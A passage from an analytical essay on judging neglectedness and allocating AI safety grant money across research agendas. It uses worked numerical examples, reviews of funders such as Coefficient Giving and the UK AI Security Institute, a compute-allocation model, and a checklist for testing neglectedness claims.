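| 150 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 125 | The same ratio |

A grant for up to 15 researchers should go entirely to A. A grant for 50 is best split into 32.5 for A and 17.5 for B, but a funder who prefers to back one agenda can put all 50 on A and achieve 91% as much. Dividing the 50 in the ideal proportions (12.5 for A, 12.5 for B and 25 for C) achieves 88%, less than backing A alone, because those proportions apply to all funders' researchers combined and C already has more than its share. Expanding every agenda by half achieves only 61%.

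The shape of the returns curve also affects the ideal split. If 100, 100 and 200 are instead the values of I × k, and returns grow with the square root of effort, the ideal shares are 17%, 17% and 67%. C then ranks slightly above B, and reaching the ideal split takes 20 new researchers instead of 50.

### Agendas that affect each other

The ideal split assumes that the agendas are independent and adds up their values. The next table shows two invented agendas without that assumption, a small one with 5 people and a large one with 20. Solving either agenda's problem is worth 1,000 units when the agendas are independent, and doubling the staff on either adds 10 percentage points to its chance of success. Dividing that gain of 100 units by headcount makes one more person worth 20 units on the small agenda and 5 on the large one.

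| How the agendas are related | Assumption | One more person on the small agenda | One more person on the large agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 20 units | 5 units |
| Substitutes: one success is enough | Chance of success is 10% for the small agenda, 80% for the large | 4 units | 4.5 units |
| Complements: both must succeed | Chance of success is 50% for the small agenda, 10% for the large | 2 units | 2.5 units |
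| Shared tools | Each person on the large agenda also does half a person's work for the small one | 6.7 units | 8.3 units |

The large agenda is the better choice in the last three rows, although the headcounts favour the small one by a factor of four.

When two agendas are substitutes, the funder multiplies each one's value by the other's chance of failure, which favours the one more likely to succeed. Other agendas are complements. For example, a method for finding hidden goals in a model may be of little use without a method for removing them. The funder then multiplies by the other agenda's chance of success, which favours the one less likely to succeed. Complements should also be funded together where possible. If both have a 10% chance of success, raising one to 20% adds 10 units, while raising both adds 30.

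The figures for substitutes assume that the two agendas fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far this holds for seven alignment techniques and seven ways they could fail. It points out that combining techniques gives no extra protection if they all fail under the same conditions. In the table's example, adding a person to the small agenda is worth nothing if that agenda can never succeed when the large one fails. Adding that person is worth the full 20 units if extra staff would help the small agenda only in cases where the large one fails. Before paying for a second approach, a funder should ask what would make the first one fail and whether the second would still work in that case.

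If the two agendas share tools, the 20 people on the large one raise the small one's effective count from 5 to 15. Shared staff cause a different problem. The small agenda's only suitable recruit may be a senior researcher who supervises four people on the large one. If those four also stop work when the researcher moves, the small agenda gains about 20 units and the large one loses about 25. Hiring an outsider for the large agenda would have gained 5.

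### How much money an agenda can use

Applied to the four agendas in the worked example with equal inputs, the filling procedure would assign the first 28 new researchers to heuristic explanations. That is nine times that agenda's estimated staff, and there may not be 28 people who could do the work.

The procedure still works if the funder caps the number of hires on an agenda. If A in the three-agenda example can take only three people, a funder paying for 15 should put the other 12 on B. A, the top-ranked agenda, then gets a fifth of the grant, and the grant achieves about a third less than it would without the cap.

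The set-up costs described earlier matter most for small grants. If setting up an organisation costs $1 million and each researcher costs $250,000 a year, a new agenda has to be three times as valuable per researcher to justify a $1.5 million grant, but only 1.1 times as valuable to justify a $10 million one. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for Project Tailwind, its call for founders, suggests that some ideas fit better as a new team at an existing organisation, and recommends that founders talk to people already working on the problem before starting something new.

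Sometimes staff time limits how much a funder can grant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker expected each new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit unspent for another year. The post adds that creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants. A funder in this position should rank grants by value per hour of investigation. If a dollar does ten times as much good on a new agenda as in a renewal, but a grantmaker can place only $2 million a year in new agendas compared with $30 million in renewals, the renewals do 1.5 times as much good per grantmaker.

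A commenter on the post used headcounts to question the shortage. The commenter extrapolated from McAleese's figures to about 1,400 people in AI safety, or 28 for each of an estimated 50 grantmakers. Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant comparison was with the people who *could* work in the field if they had funding, and also distrusted figures built on McAleese's estimates.

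What limits grantmaking can change quickly. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, written in 2023, reported that a shortage of good projects had turned into a shortage of money within a month or two. By 2026, Coefficient Giving was instead short of staff to investigate grants.

AI systems that do research also complicate the count. Suppose the five people on a small agenda direct AI systems that do the work of 45 more. If every new hire would direct just as many systems, one more person adds 20% to the effort, so counting only the people gives the right answer. But if a fixed computing budget limits the agenda's AI work, a new person adds only 2%. The funder should then count computing as well as people, and may do better to pay for more computing.

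### How other funders respond

The earlier formula for a problem with several funders assumed that the others would ignore the new money. Cotton-Barratt expects this to be roughly true in the very short term. In the medium term a grant might attract other funders by showing that an area is worthwhile, and in the long term it might displace them by using up the best opportunities.

These reactions can reverse a ranking. Suppose $100,000 produces 20 units on one agenda, 5 on another and 2 in the other work that other funders support. If those funders move 80 cents from the first agenda to their other work for every dollar the funder gives, a $100,000 grant produces 20 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6 units. If they move 50 cents from their other work to the second agenda for every dollar, the same grant there produces 5 × 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 6.5 units.

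The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gained new funders and then paused. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The early money may have attracted the later money, though OpenAI might have spent its share on alignment anyway. In the same announcement, the institute promised another round for summer 2026, but the programme's home page, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. An agenda that grew on the first round could shrink when its grants end, so a funder should check how long the existing money will last.

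Funders also differ in what they can support. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from one partner, Good Ventures, which isn't well placed to fund some areas and organisations. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimates that the organisation can usually offer other donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting those donors, but it makes sense that Good Ventures' constraints would leave such opportunities open. If the largest funder can't fund an area, marginal values there can stay high for years.

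A visible funding gap is weaker evidence. One commenter on the grantmaker post named five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't given it to them. The post's author offered four general reasons why a good group might still lack money:

- The group wants money from other sources.
- Extra money would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
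- Coefficient Giving funded the group recently and can't keep rechecking whether it needs more.
- The group is still waiting for a decision.

Only the second reason implies that another dollar there would do less good than Coefficient Giving's other options.

### How funders describe neglected work

*Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing from the research training programme MATS, describes work fellows could do for Coefficient Giving's technical team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Fellows might assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects in writing, interview outside experts for these assessments, and pitch researchers on "important neglected work". In early 2025 the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, relied more on an open call, the *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, through which it planned to award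 about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas.

The 2026 grantmaker post describes a shift towards identifying gaps, finding people to fill them and helping those people start, because many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. Under this approach, neglect can indicate a missing founder as well as missing money. The earlier post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for a recruiter to find such founders.

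In *Build something important*, a list of project ideas, Coefficient Giving says that people may already be working on a listed problem and that it wants to fund more work there, including by existing teams. This fits the ideal split, in which an agenda with many researchers can still have too few.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder's largest recent grants went to established people. A $160 million grant supports Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years goes to Redwood Research, a pioneer of control research.

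A grant that size can make an effort count out of date. At $250,000 per researcher per year, $70 million would employ 140 people for two years. Arb Research's 2025 estimate for the whole control agenda was 5–50 people, with a median of 16. Redwood also works on other problems and has to pay for computing, but even if only a quarter of the money paid for control researchers, it would add 35 people and bring the agenda to about three times that median. Anyone calling control neglected on the basis of the 2025 figure should check how Redwood has spent the money.

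The UK AI Security Institute seems to consider neglect mainly when it chooses research areas. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* focused on areas that the institute thought the safety community "currently underrates". The institute then assessed more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The number of people already working on an idea isn't one of the criteria, though innovation may partly capture it. For its separate Challenge Fund, the institute asks for research that wouldn't happen without the grant. Whether research depends on the grant is closer to what a funder wants to know than how many people already work on it.

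The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes some fields in more detail than others, mostly because the institute's staff and collaborators have worked on them more. The institute warns against taking a short entry as a sign that a field is unimportant.

A much smaller fund, the Corrigibility Research Fund, had many more applicants than it could support but almost none on some topics. It funds work on AI systems that help people notice and correct the systems' flaws. Its sole manager reports in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that over 100 applicants asked for more than $2.4 million in total, against a budget of $50,000 to $150,000. The manager initially judged about 75% of the applications not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. At the average request of about $30,000, the very promising ones alone would have needed around $300,000.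 More money would have let the fund support more of these, but not more philosophical work, mathematical formalisation or work on the overlap with AI welfare, because almost nobody had proposed any.

### Dividing a developer's computing power

Developers face a similar problem in allocating computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that initially devotes 50% of its computing to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Gan assumes that half of safety learning happens without any dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing it receives. Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up safety learning by about a fifth, and tripling it by a little over a third.

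The scenario lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developer changes nothing, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. Within that limit, the developer can raise the safety share to 14.8% throughout, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. If most of the same loss comes at the start instead, the chance falls to 51%, because early safety knowledge protects more of the remaining period and the computing is less valuable to customers then. Gan describes the results as consequences of these assumptions, not as estimates of the real risk.

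Gan mainly asks whether the extra safety computing should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing that the finished research frees. In the baseline, taking computing from customers sacrifices less if they could later use more than 63.5% of the total. That threshold depends on the assumed returns, and it rises to 95% if the computing-dependent half of safety learning grows with the 0.2 power of computing instead of the square root (an η of 0.8 instead of 0.5). The two sources then involve about the same sacrifice even if customers could use all the computing that capability research frees.

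Under the square-root assumptions, each use's share of computing is proportional to the square of its value coefficient when nothing else constrains the shares. This matches the ideal split when η is 0.5. But Gan treats safety research as a single activity and assumes its returns, so the model can't help a funder choose between alignment agendas or decide which η to use for them.

### Small grants to learn about tractability

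A funder who doubts an agenda's tractability can pay to find out more. Suppose established work yields 10 units per $1 million. A new agenda has a 20% chance of yielding 30 units per $1 million and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected yield is 6 units per $1 million. A funder with $10 million who follows the ranking will spend it all on established work and get 100 units.

Now suppose a $500,000 trial would reveal whether the new agenda works. With the remaining $9.5 million, the funder gets 285 units if it does and 95 from established work if it doesn't, for an average of 133. The trial is worth paying for even if it solves nothing itself. (The calculation ignores diminishing returns, which would reduce the gain.)

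Real trials are less reliable. If a workable agenda passes 80% of the time and an unworkable one passes 20%, the average falls to 110 units. If an unworkable agenda passes 40% of the time, even a pass leaves the new agenda no better than established work, and the funder has wasted the $500,000. Before making the grant, the funder should therefore write down which result would lead to a larger grant and which would end the project. Somebody outside the team should judge the result.

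A trial can also test something that does little to improve the decision. In Gan's model, a regulator who had to fix the computing shares in advance would gain a lot from knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability research, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce the largest possible loss.

Several funders already make grants of this kind. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists "information value" as a reason to fund new areas. Its example is Robert Miles's AI safety videos, which the fund's team was the first to support, when other funders doubted that kind of communication. The team wanted to get the videos made and also to learn whether the approach could work. Project Tailwind starts with grants of $200,000 to $2 million for 9–18 months, and founders whose ideas are going well can apply for $2 million to $20 million before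 the first grant ends.

Part-time grantmakers may be well suited to finding the smallest trials. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), which argues for giving money to people with specialised knowledge or contacts, claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This applies the marginal-value argument to the choice of grantmaker. The claim is plausible as long as the part-time grantmakers know of opportunities that the professionals have missed.

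### Checking someone else's neglectedness claim

A claim that an agenda is neglected often comes from someone who hopes to work on it. That doesn't make the claim wrong, and such people may know the agenda best. The warning signs below are reasons to ask another question before funding it:

| Warning sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The headcount has no date or comes from before a large grant | Who has received money or hired since then? |
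| The claim treats a missing figure as zero | Who looked for people on this agenda, and where? |
| The count covers only non-profits | Who does similar work at developers and universities, and how much do AI systems do? |
| The agenda is narrow but gets credit for the whole problem | How much of the problem would remain if the agenda succeeded? |
| A small share of the field's funding is the only evidence | What would the ideal share be, given the agenda's importance and tractability? |
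| The tractability score is high because nobody has done the easy work yet | Does the calculation then divide by headcount as well? |
| The estimate leaves out other approaches to the same problem | How much is this agenda worth if the leading alternative succeeds, and would both fail for the same reason? |
| Nobody has spoken to people who left or decided not to join | Did they doubt the idea, or were there no jobs? |
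| The proposal names nobody who would do the work | Whom would the next $1 million pay, and what would they be doing otherwise? |
| A funding gap is the main argument | Did other funders reject the work, or have they not looked at it yet? |
| The agenda comes first only with logarithmic returns | What happens to the ranking if η is 0.5? |
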